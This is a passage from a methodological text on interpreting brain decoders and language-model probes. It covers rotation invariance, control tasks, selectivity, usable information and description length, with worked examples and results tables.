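There is a deeper reason why similarities can stand in for the vectors. The predictions of a ridge encoding model depend on the embeddings only through YYᵀ, the table of similarities between words. If R is a rotation, RRᵀ = I, and so

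(YR)(YR)ᵀ = YRRᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ.

An encoding model gives the same predictions for a space and for any rotation of it, so explained variance can never show which axes the brain uses. Stretching the space can change the predictions, because it changes the similarities between embeddings and therefore which solutions the penalty on large weights favours.

When two spaces overlap, researchers can separate the variance both explain from the variance only one explains. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* describes doing this by fitting one model to each space and a joint model to both. Suppose the first space explains 8% of the variance, the second 6% and the two together 9%. Then 3% is unique to the first, 1% is unique to the second and 5% is shared. The shared part, which is most of the explained variance, doesn't help determine which space is the better description. The 3%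 is evidence that the first space contains something relevant that the second lacks, though a third space might contain it too.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) similarly distinguishes two claims. A model's features contain information useful for prediction if they predict held-out brain activity or improve on simple features of the stimulus. Showing that they predict better than other models' features requires a separate test. Even if one model clearly predicts best, that result doesn't show why. Language-model embeddings capture many aspects of language at once, and *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out that successful encoding doesn't reveal which components of the embedding carry the signal.

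Researchers can investigate this by removing something from the target model. *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019) explains that if a change to a sentence model doesn't lower the decoding score, the score gives no evidence that the brain recordings contain what the change removed. For instance, if a sentence model without word order can be decoded as well as one with it, a good score for the model with word order is no evidence that word order was decoded.

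The best embedding space may also differ between brain regions. *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories* compares vectors learned from text with vectors based on sensory, motor and other experience. The text-based vectors matched activity in part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in language, while the experience-based ones matched activity in part of the left temporal cortex. In left frontal and temporal regions, the text-based vectors also captured activity for action words but not for object words. A whole-brain decoder can mix signals from all these regions, so its score can't show which space fits which region.

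### Rotated and shuffled targets

Researchers can also change the target space and check whether the score stays high. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, did this to test whether language models had learned how colours and directions relate to each other or had only memorised examples. They put worked examples in the prompt and let the model answer, rather than training a probe.

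In the colour test, the prompt paired 63 colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify the amounts of red, green and blue. Six were primary and secondary colours, and the others came from one part of the colour space, such as the shades of red. The model then had to name a colour from a different part, such as a blue. Many web pages list colour names with their RGB codes, so a model could have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated all the codes together by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. "Red" now had the wrong code, but its distances to the other colours stayed the same. In a third condition, they assigned the names to the codes at random, which destroyed those relations as well.

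The table gives the results for GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020. An answer counted if it was among the model's three most probable ones.

| Concepts not in the prompt | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Compass directions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Spatial terms (left, up and so on) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

GPT-3 scored equally well after rotation, when memorised pairs would not have helped, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its scores. The drop in the random condition shows that it relied on relations between the concepts. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes the colour result as evidence that the model had learned the structure of colour space.

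GPT-3 could have got some of these answers right by copying the name of whichever colour in the prompt had the nearest code, because the six basic colours were always listed there and the lenient scoring counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". Copying works equally well after a rotation. But when Patel and Pavlick required exact matches, which copying can't produce for names missing from the prompt, the scores were lower and the pattern was the same. They acknowledge that a rough sense of which numbers are close, learned from text, may be enough for the colours they tested.

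Rotation is an informative test here because GPT-3 could have failed it. A trained linear decoder can't, because it learns the rotated weights B₁R in place of B₁. If a brain decoder scores equally well on GloVe and on a rotated GloVe, the equal scores follow from the algebra and are no evidence about the brain.

Shuffling, unlike rotation, tests a trained decoder. A rotation changes the columns of Y in the same way for every word, whereas a shuffle reorders the rows, so that "piano" might get the vector for "gravel". A decoder can memorise the shuffled pairs in the training set, but this doesn't help it with new words. A score that beats shuffled targets therefore shows that the embeddings are systematically related to the activity. It doesn't show which property of the words is responsible, or that another embedding space wouldn't do as well.

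### Replacing a word with its nearest neighbour

A decoder or encoding model can score better than it would with a shuffled target even if its match is very coarse. If "baboon" is in the training set, a model can do reasonably well on "monkey" by predicting much the same activity for both. Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024) devised a control for this in *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*.

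Goldstein and colleagues recorded from 81 electrodes on the inferior frontal gyrus of three epilepsy patients while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The analysis used one occurrence of each of 1,100 different words. The researchers trained a linear encoding model on 990 of these words and tested it on the other 110, rotating which words were held out. The model's features came from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. Unlike GloVe, GPT-2 gives a word a different vector in each context. The researchers compressed these vectors from 1,600 dimensions to 50.

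For the control, the researchers kept the trained model but replaced each test word's vector with that of the most similar training word, so "monkey" got the vector for "baboon". The predicted activity then matched the recordings for the original words significantly worse than before, both for the patients as a group and for each patient. The model had therefore used differences within groups of similar words.

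With GloVe, predictions for new words were above chance, but replacing each word's vector with its neighbour's made no significant difference. The same was true of a set of 75 yes/no features such as part of speech, prefixes and suffixes. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that GPT-2's space matches the activity more precisely than either alternative. The result for the yes/no features gives this conclusion limited support, because two nouns with the same endings may have identical features, and swapping identical vectors can't lower the score. GloVe's result isn't decisive either. The researchers say that its weaker predictions may have left too little statistical power, and the replacement did make a significant difference when they took the neighbour from the test words instead of the training words.

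Context could also explain part of GPT-2's advantage. In the main analysis, GPT-2 produced each vector after processing only the words before the target word, though the results were similar when the target word was included. "Monkey" and its neighbour occurred at different points in the story, so their vectors could reflect differences in grammatical position or likely next words, as well as in meaning. The control shows that a finer difference matters, but it doesn't identify which one.

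Good predictions from a linear model require only that some linear transformation of GPT-2's embedding space resemble the brain's. Goldstein and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two spaces must share a common geometry, arguing that a linear model only reweights features and can't reshape the geometry of the embeddings. But reweighting can change distances a great deal. If a model gives size a weight of zero, a mouse and an elephant that differed only in size end up at the same point. Goldstein and colleagues themselves call the two geometries similar but "certainly not identical", and want the results replicated in more people.

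The control also can't identify the axes. Rotating GPT-2's space leaves every word's nearest neighbour unchanged, and the encoding model's weights can compensate for the rotation, so any rotated version of the space would pass the test with the same score.

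## Limiting and measuring what the readout can compute

A linear readout can compensate for a rotation because it learns its weights after the rotation. A nonlinear readout can compensate for much more. With enough capacity and training data, it could recognise a piano from recordings of the retina, but the recognition would happen in the readout rather than the retina. Neuroscientists have mostly dealt with this by allowing only linear readouts. Machine-learning researchers have also tried to measure how much computation a readout has to do.

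### Why processing cannot add information

The problem follows from a theorem of information theory. Entropy, H(Y), measures uncertainty about the target Y in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally frequent classes, such as "instrument" and "not an instrument" on a balanced word list. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activity X. The difference between them is the mutual information,

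I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Suppose a system processes a stimulus in two stages, and the activity at the second stage, X₂, depends on the stimulus only through the activity at the first, X₁. The data processing inequality then states that

I(Y; X₂) ≤ I(Y; X₁).

A later stage of processing can keep or lose information about the stimulus, but it can't add any. Ivanova and colleagues point out that, with an unlimited readout, any property decodable at a late stage must therefore also be decodable at every earlier one.

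The "only through" condition may not hold between visual areas in the brain, because they don't form a simple chain. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas, about a third of all possible connections between pairs of visual areas exist in primates, so an area can receive information that bypassed its neighbour. The argument still works for the retina, because everything the brain learns about a picture by looking at it comes through the retina.

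In a transformer, the inequality applies to the vectors at all token positions together but not to the vector at a single position. In "the piano was out of tune", the vector for "tune" starts with no information about pianos, and later layers copy some in from the earlier words. A probe on "tune" can therefore find information at layer 10 that no readout could find at that position at layer 0. Any information that a probe finds by reading the whole sentence at layer 10 was already present in the layer 0 vectors.

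### The case for linear readouts

Later stages of processing change the format of information, which affects what a linear readout can decode. Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, used linear decoders to tell which of eight orientations a striped pattern had. They warned against nonlinear decoders, which could extract orientation even if no voxel responded more to one orientation than another, by constructing orientation filters from voxels that responded only to light and dark.

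They showed the difference with artificial data. They first gave their linear decoder images of stripes, 20 × 20 pixels each, with the position of the stripes varying at random. The decoder distinguished the stripes' orientations poorly, even when they were 90 degrees apart. Then they passed the same images through a rough imitation of V1 neurons: filters for four orientations, followed by a threshold and some noise. The linear decoder could distinguish perpendicular orientations almost perfectly from the output, much as it could from the fMRI recordings. The filters can't have added information about the stripes, so they must have made the existing information easier for the decoder to read.

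A 2 × 2 image shows why a linear decoder cannot distinguish vertical from horizontal stripes using raw pixels. Let white be +1 and black −1. Two pictures have vertical stripes (left or right column white), and two have horizontal stripes (top or bottom row white). The decoder answers "vertical" if the weighted sum of the pixels, s, plus a constant, b, is above zero. Swapping black and white turns each picture into the other one with the same orientation, and changes s to −s but leaves b the same. For the decoder to get both vertical pictures right, s + b and −s + b must both be positive, so b must be positive. For it to get both horizontal pictures right, b must be zero or negative. No linear decoder can therefore get all four right. A nonlinear decoder only has to multiply the two top pixels, which gives −1 for vertical stripes and +1 for horizontal ones.

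Naselaris and colleagues argue more generally that most of the interesting computations in the brain are nonlinear, including the one that gets from the pixels of a photograph to "teapot". If the step from brain activity to the label is linear, the brain must have done the nonlinear part. They also say, in a passage that Ritchie and colleagues quote, that a powerful enough nonlinear classifier could decode almost any feature from information that a region contains only implicitly.

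Many neuroscientists call linearly readable information "explicit" because a single neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the word for any information that downstream neurons can read out directly. They think single neurons could also implement some simple nonlinear readouts, such as one that responds to how close a pattern is to a stored example, so explicit information need not be linearly readable. They also warn that two classes may overlap in the neural code even if a linear decoder gets 65% of test items right. Such a score shows that some of the information is linearly readable, but to show that a linear boundary separates the classes, researchers would have to attribute the remaining errors to measurement noise.

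The comparison with a neuron is also loose for fMRI. A neuron receives signals from particular cells, whereas a decoder receives voxel values, each averaged over tens of thousands of cells. The decoder can also combine voxels whose cells have no common target.

### How much a linear readout can fit

A linear readout can't distinguish the four striped pictures, but with enough dimensions it can fit almost anything. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many ways of dividing N points into two classes a linear classifier can reproduce. In d dimensions, with an intercept b, the number is

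2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. The formula requires the points to be in general position, which means that they don't line up in special ways, such as three on a line or four in a plane.

In a plane, d is 2. Three points have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and the formula gives 2 · (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, so a straight line can produce all of them. Four points have 16 labellings, but the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the points are the corners of a square, a line cannot produce the two labellings that put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class. In general, a linear classifier can reproduce every labelling of up to d + 1 points, and exactly half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points.

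Brain decoders and language-model probes often have far fewer training examples than that limit. Pereira and colleagues trained a decoder on 170 words using 5,000 voxels, for which the limit is 5,001. Their decoder predicted an embedding rather than a class, but the same reasoning applies because each embedding dimension gives 170 equations with 5,001 unknowns. Many language models have 4,096-dimensional activation vectors. A linear probe on these vectors can fit any labelling of 4,000 training examples and half of all possible labellings of 8,194.

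The four striped pictures fall outside the theorem only because they all lie in one plane of the four-dimensional pixel space. A little measurement noise would move them out of that plane. A linear classifier could then use the noise to fit all four recordings perfectly, but it would fail on new recordings of the same pictures.

Testing on held-out data reveals this kind of fitting unless the test set repeats words from the training set. If it does, a linear readout with thousands of dimensions can learn an arbitrary label for each word and still do well. Control tasks with random labels are designed to expose this weakness. Requiring a readout to be linear therefore limits what it can compute from each pattern without limiting how many patterns it can remember.

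Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy". A classifier uses any information that distinguishes the conditions, including artefacts of how the data are structured, whether or not the brain uses it. The fact that a neuron could compute a weighted sum is no evidence that any neuron computes the particular sum the classifier learned.

### Motion in the visual cortex

The visual cortex provides a test, because neuroscientists know from recordings of single neurons what some of its areas do. V5/MT+ is specialised for motion, and most of its cells are selective for direction. In V1, fewer than half of the cells are sensitive to motion, and they aren't grouped into columns by direction. If accuracy measured how much an area is devoted to a property, decoders should read direction better from V5/MT+ than from V1.

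Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009), in *The Coding of Color, Motion, and Their Conjunction in the Human Visual Cortex*, showed volunteers red or green dots rotating clockwise or anticlockwise. According to Ritchie and colleagues, classification accuracy was 86% in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+. Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from the difference because the two areas may be organised differently.

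One such difference involves the edge of the window in which the stimulus appears. *Brain representations of motion and position in the double-drift illusion* describes a finding that V1, V2 and V3 respond more strongly to motion away from this edge. If dots drift to the right, voxels for the left edge become more active, so a decoder can infer the direction by comparing activity in the voxels for each edge. V5/MT+ doesn't have this bias. The bias probably doesn't fully explain the 86%, because dots that rotate around the centre of a round window move along its edge rather than away from it.

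The order of V1 and V5/MT+ can also change with the stimulus. *Differential Responses to a Visual Self-Motion Signal in Human Medial Cortical Regions* reports that classifiers distinguished wide-field motion patterns, like those people see when they move, with 71% accuracy in V5/MT+ and 53% in V1. In *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals*, V1 made up 64% of the two areas' combined importance to the decoder for real motion, but 51% for ambiguous apparent motion. A ranking of brain areas by accuracy therefore depends on which by-products of a stimulus each area carries, as well as on the areas' functions.

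### When decoding fails

A failure to decode is weak evidence that information is absent. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois et al., 2015) compared fMRI with electrode recordings from a set of face-selective areas in macaques. With fMRI, the researchers could decode the direction a face was turned in from every area, which agreed with the electrode recordings. They could not decode the face's identity with fMRI, although the electrodes showed that neurons in the anterior areas represented it very strongly. In one area, called AL, neurons encoded both properties, but fMRI revealed only the direction.

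The researchers attribute this to a lack of clustering. Neurons that prefer the same identity aren't close together, so a voxel averages over cells with conflicting preferences. If a voxel's 40,000 neurons had independent preferences, their average preference would be about 1/√40,000, or 1/200, as strong as a typical single neuron's, while the scanner noise would stay the same.

This problem doesn't arise with language models, where researchers can read every component of the activation vector exactly. But a probe can also fail because it can't read the format of the information, as with the striped pictures, because the property is encoded at another layer or token position, or because there are too few training examples. If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds on the same data, the information is present but needs further processing before a linear readout can use it. If both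 fail, any of the other explanations is still possible.

### Probes without a limit

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues disagreed with the usual advice to limit a probe's capacity. They argued that if a probe is meant to measure how much information the activity contains about a property, researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex.

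Their reasoning starts from the way researchers score probabilistic probes. A probe assigns a probability q(y|x) to each label, and its loss is the average of −log₂ q(y|x) over new examples. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit. No probe can have an expected loss below H(Y|X), so

H(Y) − loss ≤ I(Y; X).

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so limiting the probe only loosens it.

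The activity X of a language model is a function of the sentence S, so by the data processing inequality, I(Y; X) ≤ I(Y; S). If different sentences always produce different activity, as they generally do, someone with X could in principle work out S, and the two quantities are equal. The model's activity then contains exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text, and so does the activity of any other network that keeps sentences distinct, whatever it has learned.

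Encrypting a text with a fixed key has the same property. Each sentence gets its own ciphertext, so the ciphertext contains all the information about the sentence's grammar, but hardly anyone would call it a representation of grammar. Mutual information doesn't measure format, which is most of what a network can change. The argument is a good reason not to describe ordinary probing results as measurements of "how much information" a layer has, but limits on probes are still useful because researchers usually want to know how accessible the information is.

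Ivanova and colleagues argue that a readout's capacity should depend on the purpose of the study. They see no need to limit it when the goal is only to test whether a property can be predicted. When the goal is to find out whether later stages could use the property, the readout should imitate what those stages do. In studies of how activity is structured, the form of the readout is itself the hypothesis, so a simple readout that works is a more interesting result than a complex one that does.

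### Usable information

Xu and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020, in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, that keeps the bits but takes the limit on the readout into account. First choose a family V of readouts, for example all linear classifiers. Then define the uncertainty that remains for the best member of that family:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest expected loss of any readout in V that receives X.

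H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for readouts that receive no activity and can only use the frequencies of the labels. The usable information is the difference,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible readout, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the input can increase it. The four striped pictures show this when each is equally likely and V is the family of linear classifiers with probabilistic outputs. Any pixel weights that predict one vertical picture better than zero weights would also predict its black-and-white reverse worse, by at least as much. The best classifier sets all pixel weights to zero and gives each orientation a probability of 1/2. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without any picture, so the pixels contain 0 bits of linearly usable information about orientation. The product of the two top pixels, though computed from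 those same pixels, contains 1 bit.

This fits the intuition that the visual system makes something available that the retina doesn't. But the result depends on V, so the researcher still has to choose the readout's capacity. The product has more usable information than the pixels if the readouts are linear, but the same amount if they can multiply two inputs. A researcher who says that one layer has more usable information than another has to specify the kind of readout, and ideally give a reason to think the system reads its own activity in a similar way. That reason isn't obvious for transformers, where most transformations between layers are nonlinear.

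The definition also assumes the best readout in the family, but researchers have to train one on limited data. If the trained readout overfits, its loss on new examples can exceed H_V(Y|∅). The estimated V-information is then negative, even though the true value can't be negative for any ordinary choice of V.

### Information beyond a baseline

Usable information can also be measured relative to something researchers already have. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech from a late layer. Much of its success may come from the identity of the word, since "piano" is nearly always a noun. The interesting question is then what the layer adds to the word's embedding at the bottom of the network, for instance that "record" is a verb in this sentence. Hewitt and colleagues introduced a measure of this in *Conditional probing* (2021). With B for the baseline,

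I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X).

Researchers train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activity together, then subtract the second probe's loss from the first's.

Subtracting two ordinary probing scores can give a different answer from conditional probing. For example, the uncertainty about the part of speech might be 2 bits with no input, 0.6 bits with the word embedding, 0.7 bits with the late layer and 0.2 bits with both. The embedding has 1.4 bits of usable information and the late layer has 1.3, so the layer looks slightly worse than the input. Conditional probing shows that the layer adds 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 bits to what the embedding provides. The layer contains context that the embedding lacks, but it also makes the word's identity harder to read, and the ordinary score combines both effects.

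The measure leaves out any information that the baseline also has. If a network takes the fact that a piano is an instrument from the embedding and carries it in explicit form through every layer, the conditional score for those layers is zero. The score correctly shows that the layers don't add the fact, but they still contain it. The measure also still depends on V. If the baseline contains information in a form that readouts in V can't extract, and a layer makes it accessible to them, the measure counts that information as added by the layer. Researchers may or may not want to count it.

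### Description length

Usable information measures how well the best readout does, regardless of how many examples it takes to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) also takes into account how hard that readout is to find. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activity for a list of words, but only the sender knows the labels and has to transmit them in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the activity, the shorter the message can be.

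One way to do this is an online code. The sender transmits the first block of labels without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next block, at a cost of −log₂ q(y|x) bits per label. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. For K classes and a first block of t₁ labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ q(y|x) over all later labels,

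where q always comes from the probe trained on the preceding blocks.

Here is an invented example with 800 words and two classes. Without any compression the labels cost 800 bits.

| Labels in the block | Labels the probe was trained on | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
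| **Total bits** | | **270** | **390** |

A conventional comparison after training on 400 words would show no difference, since both probes end with a loss of 0.20 bits, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.87 for the correct label. The description lengths differ by 120 bits because the probe on layer A already predicted labels well after 100 examples. Voita and Titov also use a second code, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights along with its remaining errors, so a complex probe takes more bits.

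Description length handles plain memorisation well, because remembering labels already sent saves no bits on new words. But the total depends on the amount of data. If the last block in the example had 40,000 words and the loss stayed at 0.20, the totals would be 8,190 and 8,310 bits. The gap would still be 120 bits, but that is only about 1.5% of the total, so the two layers would look almost the same. The order and size of the blocks and the training method also affect the result, so description lengths are comparable only between runs that share all of these.

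The relevance of a probe's learning speed to the network is also debatable. Ivanova and colleagues welcome description length as a replacement for asking only whether a property can be extracted. But a network's earlier and later layers develop together throughout training, so the later layers may easily use a format that a new probe needs thousands of examples to learn.

### Accuracy against complexity

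Researchers can also test probes of many capacities instead of choosing one. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel and other colleagues propose training probes of varying complexity and keeping those that no other probe beats on both simplicity and accuracy. Plotting the accuracy of these probes against their complexity gives a curve. The curve rises early if the representation makes the property easy to read, and the area under it can serve as an overall score.

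A curve of accuracy against probe complexity shows more than any single score. Suppose a very simple probe reaches 80% accuracy on layer A and 60% on layer B, while a complex probe reaches 88% on layer A and 95% on layer B. A study would rank layer A higher if it used only simple probes, and layer B higher if it used only complex ones. The area under the curve discards this information, because two curves that cross can have the same area.

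Complexity is also hard to measure. The number of weights is a poor guide when a penalty keeps most of them small. The size of the weights depends on the units of the activity: if every activation becomes ten times larger, a linear probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, and the sum of their squares falls by a factor of 100. The probe is no simpler, so researchers have to put layers on a common scale before comparing their probes. Ivanova and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that one trade-off can't suit every research goal. A study of whether the next layer could use a property needs only the part of the curve for probes that resemble that layer.

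### Linear and nonlinear probes on recent models

How much nonlinearity helps varies, and often it doesn't help at all. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would solve a maths or coding problem, using its activity before it began to answer. They compared linear probes with MLPs, small neural networks with at least one nonlinear layer, on several open models from the Qwen2.5 family, a distilled DeepSeek model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which can run with low, medium or high reasoning effort.

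Some of their probes predicted how difficult a problem is for human students, others how often the model itself would solve it. These are the rank correlations between predicted and actual values for about 4,000 competition problems:

| Model | Human difficulty, linear | Human difficulty, MLP | Model's success rate, linear | Model's success rate, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
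| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The linear probe did at least as well as the MLP in nine of the ten comparisons. It also did at least as well in 12 of 15 further comparisons, where the target was success or failure. The largest exception was GPT-OSS-20B at high effort on maths problems, where the linear probe scored 0.64 and the MLP scored 0.76. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 by chance. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leaves the signal in place but makes it less linearly separable.

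One result is weak evidence for that claim, though it may be right. The same model solved 92% of these problems, so there were few failures to learn from, and small samples make such scores unstable. When the target was the success rate, the MLP's disadvantage was also greatest at high effort, where it scored 0.11 against 0.40.

On coding problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the linear probe scored 0.91 and the MLP 0.56. An MLP can approximate any linear function, so its low score must reflect how it was trained or how few examples it had, rather than missing information. An MLP that fails to beat a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that the activity contains nothing more to find. Training both probes on increasing amounts of data would help to distinguish a lack of examples from a lack of information, since the MLP should catch up only if it lacked examples.

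## Random labels, untrained networks and noise as baselines

Limiting a readout's capacity makes it harder for the readout to learn a task by itself, but doesn't show how much of its score comes from such learning. To find out, researchers can train the same readout on data from which they have removed the claimed signal. If the score stays high, something else must be producing it. Each of these controls removes something different:

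| Control | What researchers randomise | What they keep | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | Which label goes with which item | Activity, label frequencies, readout | Chance or selection |
| Control task | The label of each word | Activity, one label per word, readout | The readout memorised its training words |
| Noise in place of activity | The activity | Real labels, readout | Information reaches the readout some other way |
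| Untrained network | The network's weights | Input text, real labels, readout | The input is recoverable |

### Permutation tests

If T is the score with the real labels, and researchers shuffle the labels B times and rerun the analysis each time, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least T)/(B + 1).

If 4 of 999 runs with shuffled labels do at least as well as the run with the real labels, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Adding one to both counts includes the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, so p can't be zero. With 19 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/20.

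Researchers who probe 24 layers and report the best score have to compare it with the best of the 24 scores from each shuffle of the labels.

When researchers shuffle labels, recordings from the same group, such as six recordings of the word "piano", have to keep a shared label. Suppose a test set has ten words with six recordings each, and the readout gives all six recordings of a word the same answer. It then makes only ten independent guesses, and guessing between two labels gets at least eight of ten words right about 5% of the time. If researchers shuffle the labels of the 60 recordings separately, the same 80% accuracy looks almost impossible by chance, because 60 independent guesses reach it less than twice in a million tries.

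A small p-value shows that a relation between the activity and the labels in the training data also holds in the test data. Word length could create such a relation, and so could memorised words that occur in both sets.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise words. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". The probe could succeed by learning that the pattern for "walk" goes with "verb" (an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025), without using anything the network had computed about the role of "walk" in the sentence.

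For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "cat" draws tag 37, it has tag 37 in every sentence. They drew the tags according to their real frequencies. Because the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only word by word, by identifying each word from the activity and reproducing the tag it had in training.

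Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A selective probe does well on the real task and badly on the control task.

Random labels must be assigned to each word rather than to each occurrence, as a toy example shows. Four words occur four times each, three times in the training data and once in the test data, and the task is to decide whether the word names an instrument. The readout is a lookup table that returns the label each word had most often in training.

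| Word | True label | Shuffled labels, training | Shuffled label, test | Fixed random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| piano | yes | no, yes, no | yes | no |
| violin | yes | yes, yes, no | yes | yes |
| gravel | no | yes, no, yes | no | yes |
| shovel | no | no, no, yes | no | no |

With the true labels, the lookup table gets all four test items right. When researchers shuffle the labels across all 16 occurrences, it gets two of the four right, which is chance level. The table has only memorised four words, but a researcher who compared 100% with 50% might conclude that it had found something about instruments in the activity. With one fixed random label per word, the table again gets all four right, so its selectivity is zero.

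Researchers sometimes run one of these controls but call it by the other's name. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the image features of vision-language models. Their control task shuffles the labels, and they treat a low score on it as evidence that the probes had not just learned the task from the training data. But a probe trained on shuffled labels will do badly on new images however much it can learn from real labels. The comparison rules out chance, which was already unlikely to explain the results because the probes mostly scored above 90%.

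*Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a random answer from A to D to every question in a multiple-choice visual test. Selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real answers minus its accuracy on the random ones, was above 25 percentage points at one position in the model and below 10 at another. Cross-validation tests each probe on questions left out of its training, so memorizing the random answers can't help, and the expected control accuracy is 25% for any probe. Selectivity in this test is therefore equivalent to accuracy minus chance.

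### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers that take context into account. As a baseline, they used an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors. They compared a linear probe with an MLP that had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. All figures are percentages, and some of the control accuracies are calculated from the other two columns.

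| Activity | Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, second layer | MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained network | MLP | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

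On the first layer, the MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and by more than 21 on the control task. Its advantage on the real task could easily come from its greater ability to memorise. The linear probe also memorised a lot, since it got 71% of the meaningless tags right.

Hewitt and Liang also looked for ways to make the MLP more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, lowering accuracy on the control task to 80.6% while accuracy on the real task stayed at 97.2%. The other 990 units had therefore mostly helped the probe memorize the random labels.

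The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but it often labelled singular company names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picked up separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name, then combined them itself. If so, some of the MLP's answers reflect its own computation rather than ELMo's.

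The comparison of layers is harder to interpret. Part-of-speech accuracy is 0.6 points lower on the second layer than on the first, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher because control accuracy falls by 6 points. The whole gain in selectivity comes from words being harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer use word identity to predict the tag, while those on the second have to rely more on what ELMo computed from context. That is plausible, but selectivity would also rise if a layer made words harder to identify without changing its grammatical information. Conditional probing, described above, addresses the issue more directly by giving the probe the word's identity from the start.

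Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. In a second experiment, probes had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, as "cat" depends on "ran" in "the cat ran". The control randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Memorising which of three rules applies to each word is easier than memorising which of 45 tags does, and real grammatical dependencies are harder to predict than parts of speech. The negative figure therefore doesn't show that ELMo lacks grammatical information, and it shouldn't be compared with the 4.5 for tagging.

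Selectivity also doesn't show how much of a probe's score on the real tags came from memory. A probe that can memorise 93% of random tags may or may not have memorised the real ones. Most English words nearly always have the same tag, so memory alone could produce a high score. But words with the same tag may also have similar activity, and then the probe can learn a general rule. When selectivity is low, the score doesn't show whether the probe memorised the tags or learned a rule.

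### Holding out whole words

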